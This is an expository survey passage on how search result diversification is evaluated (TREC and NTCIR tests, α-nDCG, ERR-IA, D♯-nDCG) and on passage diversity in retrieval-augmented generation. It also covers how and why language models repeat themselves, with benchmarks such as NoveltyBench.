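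## 2009 to 2026: shared tests, rival metrics and the cost of diversity

Comparing these algorithms fairly requires the same queries, pages and judgments of which pages serve which intents. TREC, a series of shared tests, supplied these through a diversity task added to its Web Track in 2009. NTCIR, a similar series run from Japan, did so through its INTENT task in 2011.

### The TREC and NTCIR tests

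Each year, TREC's organisers wrote subtopics for 50 new queries and gave participating teams only the queries. The teams ran their systems on a 2009 crawl of about a billion web pages and submitted ranked lists. Assessors then judged each page in the top 20 results of those lists (25 in 2011) separately for each subtopic.

The organisers labelled each query ambiguous or faceted, their word for underspecified. In Golbus and colleagues' examples from 2011, a query about a high school called East Ridge is ambiguous and one about adobe Indian houses is faceted. The organisers also labelled each subtopic navigational or informational.

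At NTCIR, teams submitted phrases that might express what people wanted from a query, and the organisers grouped the phrases into intents. Ten assessors then voted on how important each intent was, and the organisers turned the votes into intent shares. Two assessors per query graded the pages for each intent.

| | TREC, 2009 to 2011 | NTCIR INTENT, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 50 a year, in English | 100 in Chinese, 100 in Japanese |
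| Source of intents | organisers, from search logs | teams' suggestions, grouped by organisers |
| Intent shares | all equal | from assessors' votes |
| Judgments | relevant or not (graded in 2011) | grades from 0 to 4 |
| Main metric | α-nDCG, then ERR-IA from 2010 | D♯-nDCG |

The number of queries mattered a great deal. On the Chinese data, 51% of pairs of systems had significantly different D♯-nDCG scores, in the statistical sense, with all 100 queries, but only 27% did with 50. This was a worst case, because the 50 queries removed were those on which the systems differed most. Dropping ten queries in the same way swapped the top two systems and moved the fifth to eleventh place. A TREC ranking based on 50 queries could therefore have looked quite different with a different 50.

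Replacing the voted intent shares with a simple scale, such as 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 for three intents in order of popularity, barely changed how the systems ranked. Knowing which intents are more common may therefore be enough to compare systems. That would help, because votes and click logs are both poor guides to exact shares.

The official results don't show how much of a system's score came from diversification, because the systems also differed in how well they found relevant pages. Chandar and Carterette sorted the 48 rankings submitted to TREC in 2009 into low, medium and high classes for relevance and for diversity, and 41 fell into the same class for both. Controlled comparisons that start from one ranking, like those described earlier, are more informative. The best algorithms raised α-nDCG by about 0.10 in an experiment by Santos and colleagues and by 0.13 in Dang and Croft's test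 of PM-2, which used the official subtopics. When xQuAD used search engines' suggestions instead, it raised the score by at most about 0.03 and sometimes lowered it. A gain of 0.10 to 0.13 is therefore closer to what good algorithms can achieve with good intents than to what a typical search engine is likely to gain.

### Four alternatives to α-nDCG

α-nDCG treats all nuggets as equally wanted, ignores how well earlier pages covered a nugget, and needs an ideal list that nobody can compute quickly. The alternatives each fix some of this.

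Intent-aware averages, which Agrawal and colleagues used to score IA-Select, add the intent shares. If Mᵢ is an ordinary metric's score for intent i alone, then

M-IA = Σ (share of intent i) · Mᵢ.

An average like this can reward repetition. Amigó and colleagues show this for average precision, which adds up the precision at the position of each relevant page and divides by the number of relevant pages in the collection. Suppose half of the people who type "jaguar" want the car and half want the cat, and the collection has four relevant pages for each. Two car pages in a row score (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 for the car and 0 for the cat, which average 0.25. A car page followed by a cat page scores 0.25 for the car and 0.125 for the cat, which average about 0.19.

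ERR-IA avoids this problem by averaging a metric that has diminishing returns of its own, expected reciprocal rank:

ERR = Σ (1/k) · R(k) · Π (1 − R(j)).

R(k) is the probability that the page at position k satisfies a user with the given intent, and the product runs over the pages above it. The user reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying page. The list scores 1 if that page is first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. R depends on the page's grade, so an excellent page reduces the value of later pages on the same intent more than a page that mentions it only in passing.

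The two metrics are closely related. If every relevant page has R = α, a page on an intent that r earlier pages have served contributes α(1 − α)^r before the position discount, so credit shrinks just as it does in α-nDCG. The remaining differences are that the other metric uses intent shares, has no ideal list, and discounts by 1/k, which falls much faster than α-nDCG's logarithmic discount.

Clarke, Kolla and Vechtomova (2009), in *An Effectiveness Measure for Ambiguous and Underspecified Queries*, proposed another discount. Their metric, novelty- and rank-biased precision (NRBP), keeps the credit for nuggets from α-nDCG but multiplies it by the probability that the user gets that far:

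NRBP = Σ p^(k−1) · Σ J(k, i) · (1 − α)^r.

As before, J(k, i) is 1 if page k contains nugget i. The patience p is the probability that the user goes on from one result to the next, an interpretation that the logarithm in α-nDCG lacks. With p = 0.8, NRBP weights the first few results more evenly than the other metrics do, and its weights then fall quickly.

| Weight of position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
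|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ERR-IA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| NRBP, p = 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

D♯-nDCG keeps relevance and diversity apart and adds them at the end. Each page gets a single gain, the sum over intents of the intent's share times the page's gain for that intent. Ordinary nDCG with these gains is called D-nDCG. Since a page's gain doesn't depend on the pages above it, sorting by gain produces the exact ideal list. D-nDCG therefore has no penalty for repetition, and the final score adds intent recall, which is another name for subtopic recall:

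D♯-nDCG = γ · (intent recall) + (1 − γ) · D-nDCG,

with γ normally set to 0.5. NTCIR also plotted the two parts against each other, so that a team could see whether its system was weak on relevance or on coverage.

### A pair of lists on which two metrics disagree

In the earlier "UPS" example, the parcel company has a 70% share, power supplies 20% and the university 10%. Assume that each page serves one meaning, that all pages do so equally well, and that the collection holds at least three pages about the parcel company. One list of three results contains only parcel company pages, while another contains one page for each meaning.

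| | Parcel, parcel, power supply | Parcel, power supply, university |
|---|---|---|
| Intent recall | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| D-nDCG | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| D♯-nDCG | 0.75 | **0.79** |
| ERR-IA if a page satisfies 50% of its users | **0.47** | 0.42 |
| ERR-IA if a page satisfies 90% of its users | 0.72 | **0.75** |

D♯-nDCG scores the list that covers all three meanings higher. When each page satisfies only half of the users who want its meaning, ERR-IA scores the repetitive list higher, with some justification, because that list satisfies 62.5% of all users and the other satisfies 50%. When each page satisfies 90% of the users who want its meaning, the repetitive list satisfies 87.3% of all users and the other satisfies 90%. ERR-IA accounts for this difference because its formula includes satisfaction. The university makes up a third of the intent recall score even though only a tenth of users want it.

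ERR-IA can also favour repetition even when it leaves more users unsatisfied. Suppose the car and the cat are equally common meanings of "jaguar", and each relevant page satisfies half of the users who want that meaning. One list has two car pages followed by three useless results. Another has a car page, three useless results and then a cat page. The first list satisfies 37.5% of users and the second 50%, but their ERR-IA scores are 0.31 and 0.30. ERR-IA discounts lower positions so steeply that a repeated meaning in second place adds more to the score than a new meaning in fifth. α-nDCG, with α = 1/2, scores the second list higher.

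This may be part of what Leelanupab, Zuccon and Jose (2013) found in *Is Intent-Aware Expected Reciprocal Rank Sufficient to Evaluate Diversity?*. They compared ERR-IA's scoring with two user models, one for extrinsic and one for intrinsic diversity, both of which put coverage of intents first and redundancy second. ERR-IA gave too little weight to coverage and too much to redundant relevant pages. But a model that puts coverage first will disagree with any metric that trades coverage against the chance of satisfying a larger group, so the finding depends on accepting the user models.

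Simulations by Chandar and Carterette gave a similar result. When they varied a list's relevance, its diversity and how early it reached its full coverage, the last of these explained 29% of the variation in ERR-IA and diversity explained 22%. For α-nDCG, the figures were 16% and 47%. Intent-aware average precision did worst in their main simulation, where the choice of topics explained 42% of its variation and diversity only 20%.

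### Reliability, axioms and people's preferences

One test of a metric is its discriminative power, the share of system pairs for which it finds a statistically significant difference. On the Chinese NTCIR data, D♯-nDCG separated 140 of 276 pairs and a normalised ERR-IA separated 109. Sakai and Song (2011), in *Evaluating Diversified Search Results Using Per-Intent Graded Relevance*, had added graded judgments to the 2009 TREC data and concluded that the D♯ metrics had several advantages over α-nDCG and intent-aware averages. They also found that, with the right metric, a diversity test can be as reliable as an ordinary test with the same number of topics.

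The advantage is not universal. When Golbus and colleagues tuned the parameters of each metric on the 2010 and 2011 TREC rankings, all of them separated roughly 60% to 68% of pairs of systems. A metric can also separate systems reliably because they differ in relevance rather than diversity. Golbus and colleagues suspected that this was mostly what was happening, so they built 50 artificial systems that returned only relevant pages, in random order. Discriminative power fell to about a tenth of its former level, which they took as evidence that the metrics respond more to relevance than to diversity. But none of the random systems was consistently more diverse than another, so a good metric should have found few significant differences between them. Santos and colleagues provided better evidence for the same conclusion when they found that removing irrelevant pages raised α-nDCG more than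 diversifying did.

The ten axioms of Amigó and colleagues give another basis for choosing a metric. NRBP fails the same four as α-nDCG. ERR-IA meets all five axioms about diversity but fails two of the five about relevance. One of these requires that several relevant pages slightly further down be able to beat a single one at the top. Under a discount of 1/k, n relevant pages that follow n irrelevant ones score at most about 69% of what one relevant page scores in first place, however large n is. D♯-nDCG fails five axioms, including the basic one about redundancy. Once a list has covered two equally common intents, another page on either adds the same amount to the score, even if nine earlier pages served one intent and only one served the other.

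Amigó and colleagues designed rank-biased utility to satisfy all ten constraints. It modifies ERR-IA by replacing the factor 1/k with a patience factor p^k and subtracting a small penalty for each result the user has to inspect. A system therefore scores lower if it pads the end of its list with irrelevant pages.

Sakai and Zeng (2020), in *Diversified Search Evaluation Measures That Align with User Perception*, tested which metrics agree with people by collecting judgments from 15 students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Each student compared 1,127 pairs of result pages from the Japanese NTCIR data, covering 43 queries. For every pair, they said which page was more relevant overall and which would probably satisfy more of the people who typed the query. The main measure was how often a metric scored the student's preferred page higher, counting only cases where the student chose the same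 page for both questions.

| Metric or student | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Most typical student | 77.2% |
| D♯-nDCG | 74.8% |
| Intent recall alone | 73.3% |
| Rank-biased utility, p = 0.99 | 73.1% |
| nDCG-IA | 71.6% |
| Median student | 71.1% |
| ERR-IA | 69.7% |
| Least typical student | 62.0% |

D♯-nDCG did best of the 21 metrics in the study, which didn't include α-nDCG or NRBP. It beat ERR-IA by a statistically significant margin and was the only metric not significantly below the most typical student. Yet it fails five of the ten axioms, while the metric that satisfies all ten came a little lower. Sakai and Zeng concluded that satisfying a set of axioms doesn't guarantee agreement with users.

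Two features of the study may have favoured the D♯ metrics. Sakai and Zeng kept only pairs that differed by at least 0.1 in both precision and intent recall, so intent recall, which is half of D♯-nDCG, never tied. The students were also guessing what other people would want, and a page that visibly covers several meanings may look as though it would satisfy more users, even if nearly everyone wants the same meaning. Still, intent recall on its own did well for such a simple measure, coming close to the best metric and beating every intent-aware average.

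### Novelty alone, and diversifying only some queries

MMR and similar methods assume that a page unlike those already chosen probably adds something useful. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis tested this assumption for web search in 2012. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) reports that promoting pages merely because they differed from earlier ones did not consistently beat a plain ranking. Santos and colleagues distinguished this kind of novelty from covering more of a query's possible meanings, since two pages can use different words for the same intent.

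The effect of diversifying results also depends on the starting ranking. When Chandar and Carterette applied MMR to their simulated lists, α-nDCG improved most for lists with high relevance and medium diversity. It fell for lists that were already diverse, probably because reordering pushed out pages that had covered an intent. The average changes were only a few hundredths in either direction.

Some queries also leave a diversification algorithm little to do. Golbus and colleagues measured this by how many subtopics a random selection of relevant pages would cover. For "arkadelphia health club", all 25 relevant pages served one of the two subtopics and 21 of them also served the other, so almost any list of relevant pages covers both. For "bellevue", 254 of the 313 relevant pages served one subtopic, while two others had four pages each, so a system has to look for them. When Golbus and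 colleagues gave more weight to queries like "bellevue", the ERR-IA ranking of the 2010 systems was almost unrelated to the original (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order). Systems that do well on average evidently do not always do well when diversification is hard.

These findings suggest diversifying results for only some queries. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis developed a method for this, which Brouillette and colleagues call selective diversification. It uses features of the query, such as its predicted ambiguity, to decide whether to diversify. This can avoid diversification for most queries, since by estimates from Microsoft's log only about 10% to 16% showed signs of needing a range of results.

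But ambiguous queries are also where diversification works least well. In *IntenT5*, MacAvaney, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on a collection of queries to predict what users might add to a short one. Their system scored each page against these predicted intents and passed the scores to an algorithm such as xQuAD or PM-2. Across six TREC test sets, this improved diversity, sometimes by more than Google's suggestions did. The gains came mostly from queries with one meaning and several aspects. On ambiguous queries, both the system and the alternatives struggled to beat a plain ranking.

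For the query "penguins", a plain neural ranker filled the top five places with passages about the bird and put the first passage about the Pittsburgh ice hockey team in 158th place. In the diversified list, three of the top five were about the team. MacAvaney and colleagues tried two ways of making the model produce more varied meanings. Both helped in individual cases like this one, but the researchers found too little evidence of an overall improvement.

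### When the reader is a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves passages and adds a few of them to a language model's input, and the model answers from them. Diversity matters here only if it improves the answer. Popular software for building these systems offers MMR as an option, but earlier studies disagreed about whether it helps.

Brouillette and colleagues compared selection methods on the same pools of passages, so that any differences in results would come from the methods. Their main data came from HotpotQA, whose questions each need two supporting passages. For each question, they chose five passages from a pool of about 100. The baseline, nearest-neighbour selection, uses an encoder to turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and takes the five passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

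The table gives results for clean pools, which have no added copies. Coverage is the share of the pool's supporting passages that made the top five. Spread is the average distance between the chosen passages. The last column shows how often a language model's answer exactly matched the correct one.

| Selection | Coverage | α-nDCG | Spread | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 78.7 | 76.5 | 0.45 | 50.8% |
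| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 0.46 | 50.3% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 72.8 | 72.5 | 0.51 | 47.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 58.6 | 62.5 | 0.57 | 41.6% |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 48.1 | 55.4 | 0.63 | 36.4% |

Each reduction in λ increased the spread and made everything else worse. Better tuning would not have helped much, since even a selector given the correct passages and able to pick the best method and setting for every question would have improved only 5.8% of questions and raised average coverage by 3.1 points. Improving the relevance estimates helped far more. When a slower model rescored each passage by processing it together with the question, the share of all supporting passages found in the top five rose from 74.8% to 89.6%. Applying MMR afterwards reduced this to at most 84.6%.

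### Why spread rose while α-nDCG fell

Spread measures how far apart the chosen passages are, regardless of whether they are useful, while α-nDCG gives credit only for supporting passages. Brouillette and colleagues think that the passages that answer different parts of a question usually lie close together, near the question. If so, choosing passages that are farther apart replaces useful ones with ones that are only loosely related, so the two measures need not rise together.

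Answering one HotpotQA question required the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Nearest-neighbour selection returned the honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, but not "George V". MMR at λ = 0.5 kept the 1925 list and added articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath. This set was much more varied but still lacked "George V".

The most extreme case was ArguAna, a test in which the query is an argument and the one relevant document is its counterargument. The two are so similar that giving any preference to documents less like the query loses the right one. MMR at λ = 0.5 cut nDCG for the top ten results from 38.3 to 0.2, on a scale of 0 to 100.

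### When copies fill the pool

Brouillette and colleagues then added near-duplicates to the HotpotQA pools by shuffling the sentences of existing passages, and kept each pool the same size. Half of the copies came from supporting passages. The test was deliberately harsh, because copies of one supporting passage can fill all five places and leave no room for the other.

Nearest-neighbour selection's coverage fell quickly as copies were added, to 71.1% when they equalled 10% of the pool and to 52.6% when they equalled 100%. MMR at λ = 0.7 stayed at 73% to 75% throughout. With the most copies, MMR also led to more correct answers, 47.8% compared with 41.7% for nearest-neighbour selection.

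The balance tipped when between 0.12% and 0.30% of all pairs of passages were near-duplicates, depending on the encoder and data set. A pool of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs, so this is only about 6 to 15 near-duplicate pairs, which a developer skimming the pool might well miss.

Duplication mattered much less when a question needed only one piece of evidence. On SciFact, where 92% of queries have a single relevant document, neither tuned MMR nor the paper's own method differed significantly from nearest-neighbour retrieval at any level of duplication.

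Repetition from overlapping text had smaller effects. Many systems cut documents into overlapping pieces, so Brouillette and colleagues divided passages into 60-word windows, each sharing up to three quarters of its words with the next. At the greatest overlap on HotpotQA, tuned MMR covered 76.6% and nearest neighbours 75.0%. The gap was much wider on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four passages, at 85.0% to 73.2%. These figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use than those with injected copies, though any window from a supporting passage counts as a success, even if it lacks the relevant sentence.

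Earlier studies may have disagreed because some used more repetitive pools than others. Brouillette and colleagues point out that the studies reporting gains from diversity mostly used long documents cut into pieces, repeated searches that fetched overlapping text, or weaker encoders. Those that found no gain used pools with little repetition.

### A rule for when to diversify

Their decision rule compares h, the number of separate pieces of evidence the question needs, with T, an estimate of how many distinct passages the nearest-neighbour selection contains. If T is below h, the system uses MMR with λ = 0.7. Otherwise it keeps the nearest neighbours.

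To find T, the system compares each of the k chosen passages with the others, puts the similarities in a k-by-k table, divides them by k and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. Then

T = exp(−Σ eᵢ · ln eᵢ),

where the eᵢ are the eigenvalues. This is known as the Vendi score. Five copies of one passage give T = 1, and five completely unrelated passages give T = 5. Four copies of one passage plus an unrelated one give about 1.65, so for a question that needs two pieces of evidence the system would diversify. On the clean HotpotQA pools, T averaged about 3.1. For a question that needs one piece, the rule never diversifies, because T cannot be below 1.

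The table shows the share of supporting passages that each policy covered on HotpotQA, where h = 2.

| Copies added, relative to pool | Always nearest neighbours | Always MMR | Decision rule | Questions on which the rule diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 76.7 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 15.5% |
| 10% | 71.1 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 81.0% |
| 25% | 54.5 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 90.0% |
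| 100% | 52.6 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 92.9% |

The rule stayed within a point of the better fixed policy at each level, and it needed no information about how many copies the pool contained. Brouillette and colleagues chose the threshold from the data and got 1.83, but anything from 1.5 to 2.5 worked almost as well. Averaged over all the levels tested, the rule achieved 60% of the improvement available to the hypothetical selector that knew the correct passages.

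The rule's main practical weakness is that it depends on h. Brouillette and colleagues took this number from the annotations in the test data, which a working system wouldn't have, and didn't test the rule with estimated values. The number of relevant documents can also be a bad substitute. TREC-COVID averages 493 relevant documents per query, many of which could replace one another, so the rule diversified every time and lowered scores by up to 2 points on pools with little repetition.

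Brouillette and colleagues also tried a gentler alternative to MMR, which they called RNG-Score. It ranks each passage w by

d(q, w) + Σ max(0, d(q, w) − d(v, w) + γ),

with the lowest scores first. Here d is distance, q is the question, and the sum runs over the passages v that are closer to the question than w is. A passage pays a penalty only if a better match lies near it, so a distant passage gains nothing from being different, and γ controls how near counts. In the honours example, this method found the article on George V. With a tuned γ, it covered 79.0% on clean pools, about the same as nearest neighbours. With the most copies it reached 65.2%, well above nearest neighbours but below MMR. It is therefore the safer choice when nobody has checked the pool for repetition, though not the best one for a pool known to be full of copies.

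The finding that clean pools need no diversification applies to questions with one correct answer. Brouillette and colleagues explicitly exclude tasks in which a variety of answers is itself useful. Their rule would also miss the problem that ambiguous requests pose, because T counts distinct texts, and distinct texts can serve the same intent. For the query "jaguar", five different articles about the car could easily give T = 3. With h = 2, the rule would keep all five, and users who wanted the cat would get no relevant results.

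## 2020 to 2026: language models repeat themselves, and how this is measured

People who ask questions, like people who type search queries, often don't specify which answer they want. For *AmbigQA* (2020), Min, Michael and colleagues took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid online workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. Over half of the questions in their development and test data had more than one. For example, someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in cinemas on 16 November.

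That share is much higher than the estimate of about 16% for web queries in earlier studies, probably because the workers looked for finer distinctions. In a sample of 100 questions, 23% used a name that could refer to more than one thing, such as the American football players Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III. In 39%, the question left open which event it meant, as when a television couple marries informally in one season and legally in another.

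A language model could cover several answers through repeated sampling, but only if the samples differ. Recent experiments show that they often barely do.

### Which requests have several good answers

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) classifies requests by whether they are specific enough to answer without guessing what the user wants, and by whether their valid answers form a finite set or have no practical limit.

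| | Finite set of answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "Why do people lie?" |
| Sufficiently specified | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025." | "Write a poem about AI." |

In this scheme, "underspecified" includes ambiguous requests such as "UPS". The finite column is easier to score because a researcher can check samples against a list. For the other column, the researcher must first group the answers into types, such as themes or methods of proof.

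The second axis counts valid answers, not intents. Countless poems could be written about AI, but a user who wants one may be happy with any good one. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) therefore separates ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones with open-ended answers. It also separates questions that are obviously ambiguous, such as "Who won?", from those that only someone who knows the subject would recognize as ambiguous. The Harry Potter question seems to be the second kind.

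To see how common such requests are, Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 short questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It labelled about 75% as having more than one valid answer and a similar share as underspecified. These figures depend heavily on the instructions, under which GPT-4o was to count a question as having more than one valid answer if different people could answer it differently.

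### Ten samples, two to four names

Kirsten and colleagues asked ten models to write about a well-known physicist, chemist, composer, computer scientist, poet or woman philosopher. They asked for several formats, such as a poem, a quote or a short article, which made 36 prompts. Ten samples from the same model named only 1.9 to 4 different valid people on average.

The study included an older and a newer model from each of five families. In four of the five, the newer model named fewer people.

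| Family | Older model: names in ten samples | Newer model: names in ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o: 2.5 | GPT-5.2: 2.2 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash: 3.5 | 3 Flash: 1.9 |
| Llama | 3.1 8B: 3.5 | 4 Scout: 2.0 |
| Qwen | 2.5 3B: 4.0 | 3 4B: 2.8 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B: 2.9 | Ministral 3 8B: 3.2 |

These comparisons show no sign that the problem is going away, though the models in each pair differ in more than age, and the gap between the two GPT models is within the margin of error. In the most extreme case, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking in all 100 of its short articles on a physicist.

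Raising the temperature of Gemini 3 from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference. In one pair of examples, a higher temperature changed the title and the prose, but both texts were still about the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

Models also repeated themselves when writing proofs. When Kirsten and colleagues asked models to prove that there are infinitely many primes, ten samples contained only Euclid's proof, although the literature contains at least 200. On another theorem, the GPT models tended to use one approach and the Gemini models another, so the method a student sees may depend on which company's model they use.

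Together, the ten models named only 70 of the 1,077 physicists on Wikipedia's list, or about 6%. That figure probably overstates the problem, since the prompts asked for someone well known and many people on the list are not. It is also unclear how many users are worse off, because someone who asks once for a famous physicist may be content with Einstein. Kirsten and colleagues give a stronger example, in which students in a class each ask a model for help and all hand in essays on Einstein.

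The models could produce the missing names. When each new prompt listed the people already named and told Gemini 3 to avoid them, it produced an average of 88 valid names in 100 attempts. Ordinary sampling produced only about 3% as many.

### One interpretation in 25 programs

Interpretations are easier to count for programs than for prose, because a computer can run the programs. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave three models short Python tasks that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They ran the programs the models wrote and counted two as the same interpretation if their outputs matched on every test input.

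Depending on the model and kind of rewriting, 50% to 73% of the tasks produced only one interpretation in ten samples. With 25 samples, 24% to 62% still did. The models might still be able to produce other interpretations of these tasks. By Richter and Papadakis's formula, 25 matching samples only show, with 95% confidence, that all other interpretations together have a probability below about 11%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 samples.

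Settling on one interpretation is a problem only when the user wants a different one, which was often the case. In 23% to 55% of the rewritten tasks, all ten samples followed the same interpretation and failed the hidden tests, compared with about 10% of the original tasks. One original task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the tests required the largest whole number. Its interpretation is reasonable, and other users may well have wanted it, but none of its samples followed the other one.

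### Why models repeat themselves

Most explanations concern post-training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and the stages of post-training turn it into an assistant. In one common method, people rate responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then makes highly rated responses more likely.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters are part of the cause because people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. They describe the reward for a response y as

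r(y) = r₀(y) + w · log π₀(y),

where r₀ is the true quality of the response, π₀ is its probability under the base model, and w is the strength of the preference for typical text. To estimate w, they used 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The response that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with w at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another.

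Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is a model whose probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y)^γ · exp(r₀(y)/β), with γ = 1 + w/β.

Equally good responses have the same second factor, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. It has the same effect as applying a temperature of 1/γ to whole responses. Suppose a base model has three equally good responses, one for each of three meanings of "Mercury".

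| γ | Planet | Element | God |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

A modest lead for the planet in the base model becomes near certainty, even though nobody rated the planet response as better.

The evidence for w has a weakness, because the pairs matched on correctness but not on qualities such as clarity. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of w may reflect real quality rather than bias.

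Another possible explanation is the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of the open model Olmo 3 through post-training. They drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the samples differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Training on example responses | Training on preferred and rejected pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
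|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training with different data, and lost their diversity at different stages. Think's example responses came from only two other models, which may explain its large early loss. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's training started from the Think model after Think's first stage. But the difference between the two models may explain why studies disagree about which stage causes the loss. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training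 data.

Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of programming tasks, so most of the variety lost there was among wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's diversity, but a judge model rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time.

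### When the prompt asks for randomness

Some prompts state how often each answer should appear, so a model can't justify repeating one answer on the grounds that it is the best. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities. When two options had unequal probabilities, GPT-4o's choices were 0.117 away from the target on a standard measure of distance, with no variation between runs. A model that always picks the likelier option would be exactly this far from a target of 70% to 30%.

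*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model can give the same option in over 94% of samples even when all options should be equally likely. For some targets, the leading option's score was more than 14 points above the next, which makes it about 1.2 million times as likely at temperature 1. Doubling the temperature halves the gap to 7 points, but the leading option is still about 1,100 times as likely.

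Not all prompts produce such extreme results. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. Common forms and subjects often produced repetitive poems, but unusual prompts produced nearly as much diversity as human poets do, and some novelty appeared everywhere when the number of samples was very large. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, on some data, some models are more varied than the human texts they should match. Mode collapse is therefore common but not universal, and a developer has to measure it for the model and prompts in question.

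### NoveltyBench: counting responses that differ in a useful way

Measuring repetition requires deciding when two responses count as different. Comparing their words is misleading, because responses can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. In Karouzos and colleagues' creative writing test, post-training raised the Think model's score for varied wording from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

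*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on usefulness instead. It treats two responses as functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent.

The test has 1,100 prompts. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote 100 of them, which ask for random choices, facts, creative writing or opinions, and selected the other 1,000 from WildChat. Each model produces ten separate samples per prompt at temperature 1. The software goes through the samples in order and compares each with one random member of every group formed so far. The sample joins the first group whose randomly chosen member is equivalent to it, or starts a new group if there is none. The distinct count is the final number of groups.

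A small language model decides whether two responses are equivalent. The researchers trained it on 1,000 pairs they had labelled themselves, and it agreed with their labels on 79% of 100 further pairs, though an appendix gives the figure as 71%. If it made mistakes on a random 21% of comparisons, ten equivalent responses would form about 2.1 groups on average, and ten completely different ones only about 5.4. Actual scores range more widely, from 1.76 to 6.74, so the mistakes are probably concentrated in borderline cases. Even so, small differences between models' scores mean little.

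The distinct count ignores quality, so the benchmark also has a utility score. It borrows the patience p, here the probability that the user asks for another response, from rank-biased precision, a search metric that Moffat and Zobel published in 2008. For k responses,

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new(i) · u(i).

Here new(i) is 1 if response i is not equivalent to any earlier one and 0 otherwise, and u(i) is a reward model's estimate of the quality of response i, from 1 to 10. The factor in front scales the result so that ten different responses of quality 10 score 10. This is essentially the search metric NRBP with α = 1 and one graded nugget per response.

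Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set p to 0.8. With ten responses, the first has a weight of 0.224, the second 0.179 and the tenth 0.030. A model that gives ten equivalent responses of quality 9 scores 2.0, while one that gives ten different responses of quality 4 scores 4.0.

These are some of the scores from early 2025.

| Model | Distinct responses in ten | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
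| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

One perfect response repeated ten times would score 2.24, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's other nine samples added little benefit. Smaller models generally gave more varied responses than larger ones in the same family. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest distinct count but gave much weaker responses, which shows why the utility score is needed.

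People gave more varied answers than most of the models. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five samples shown in the paper, while eight of the researchers each named a different car. But one person would probably give the same recommendation each time. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also acknowledge that their test doesn't show how much variety users want.

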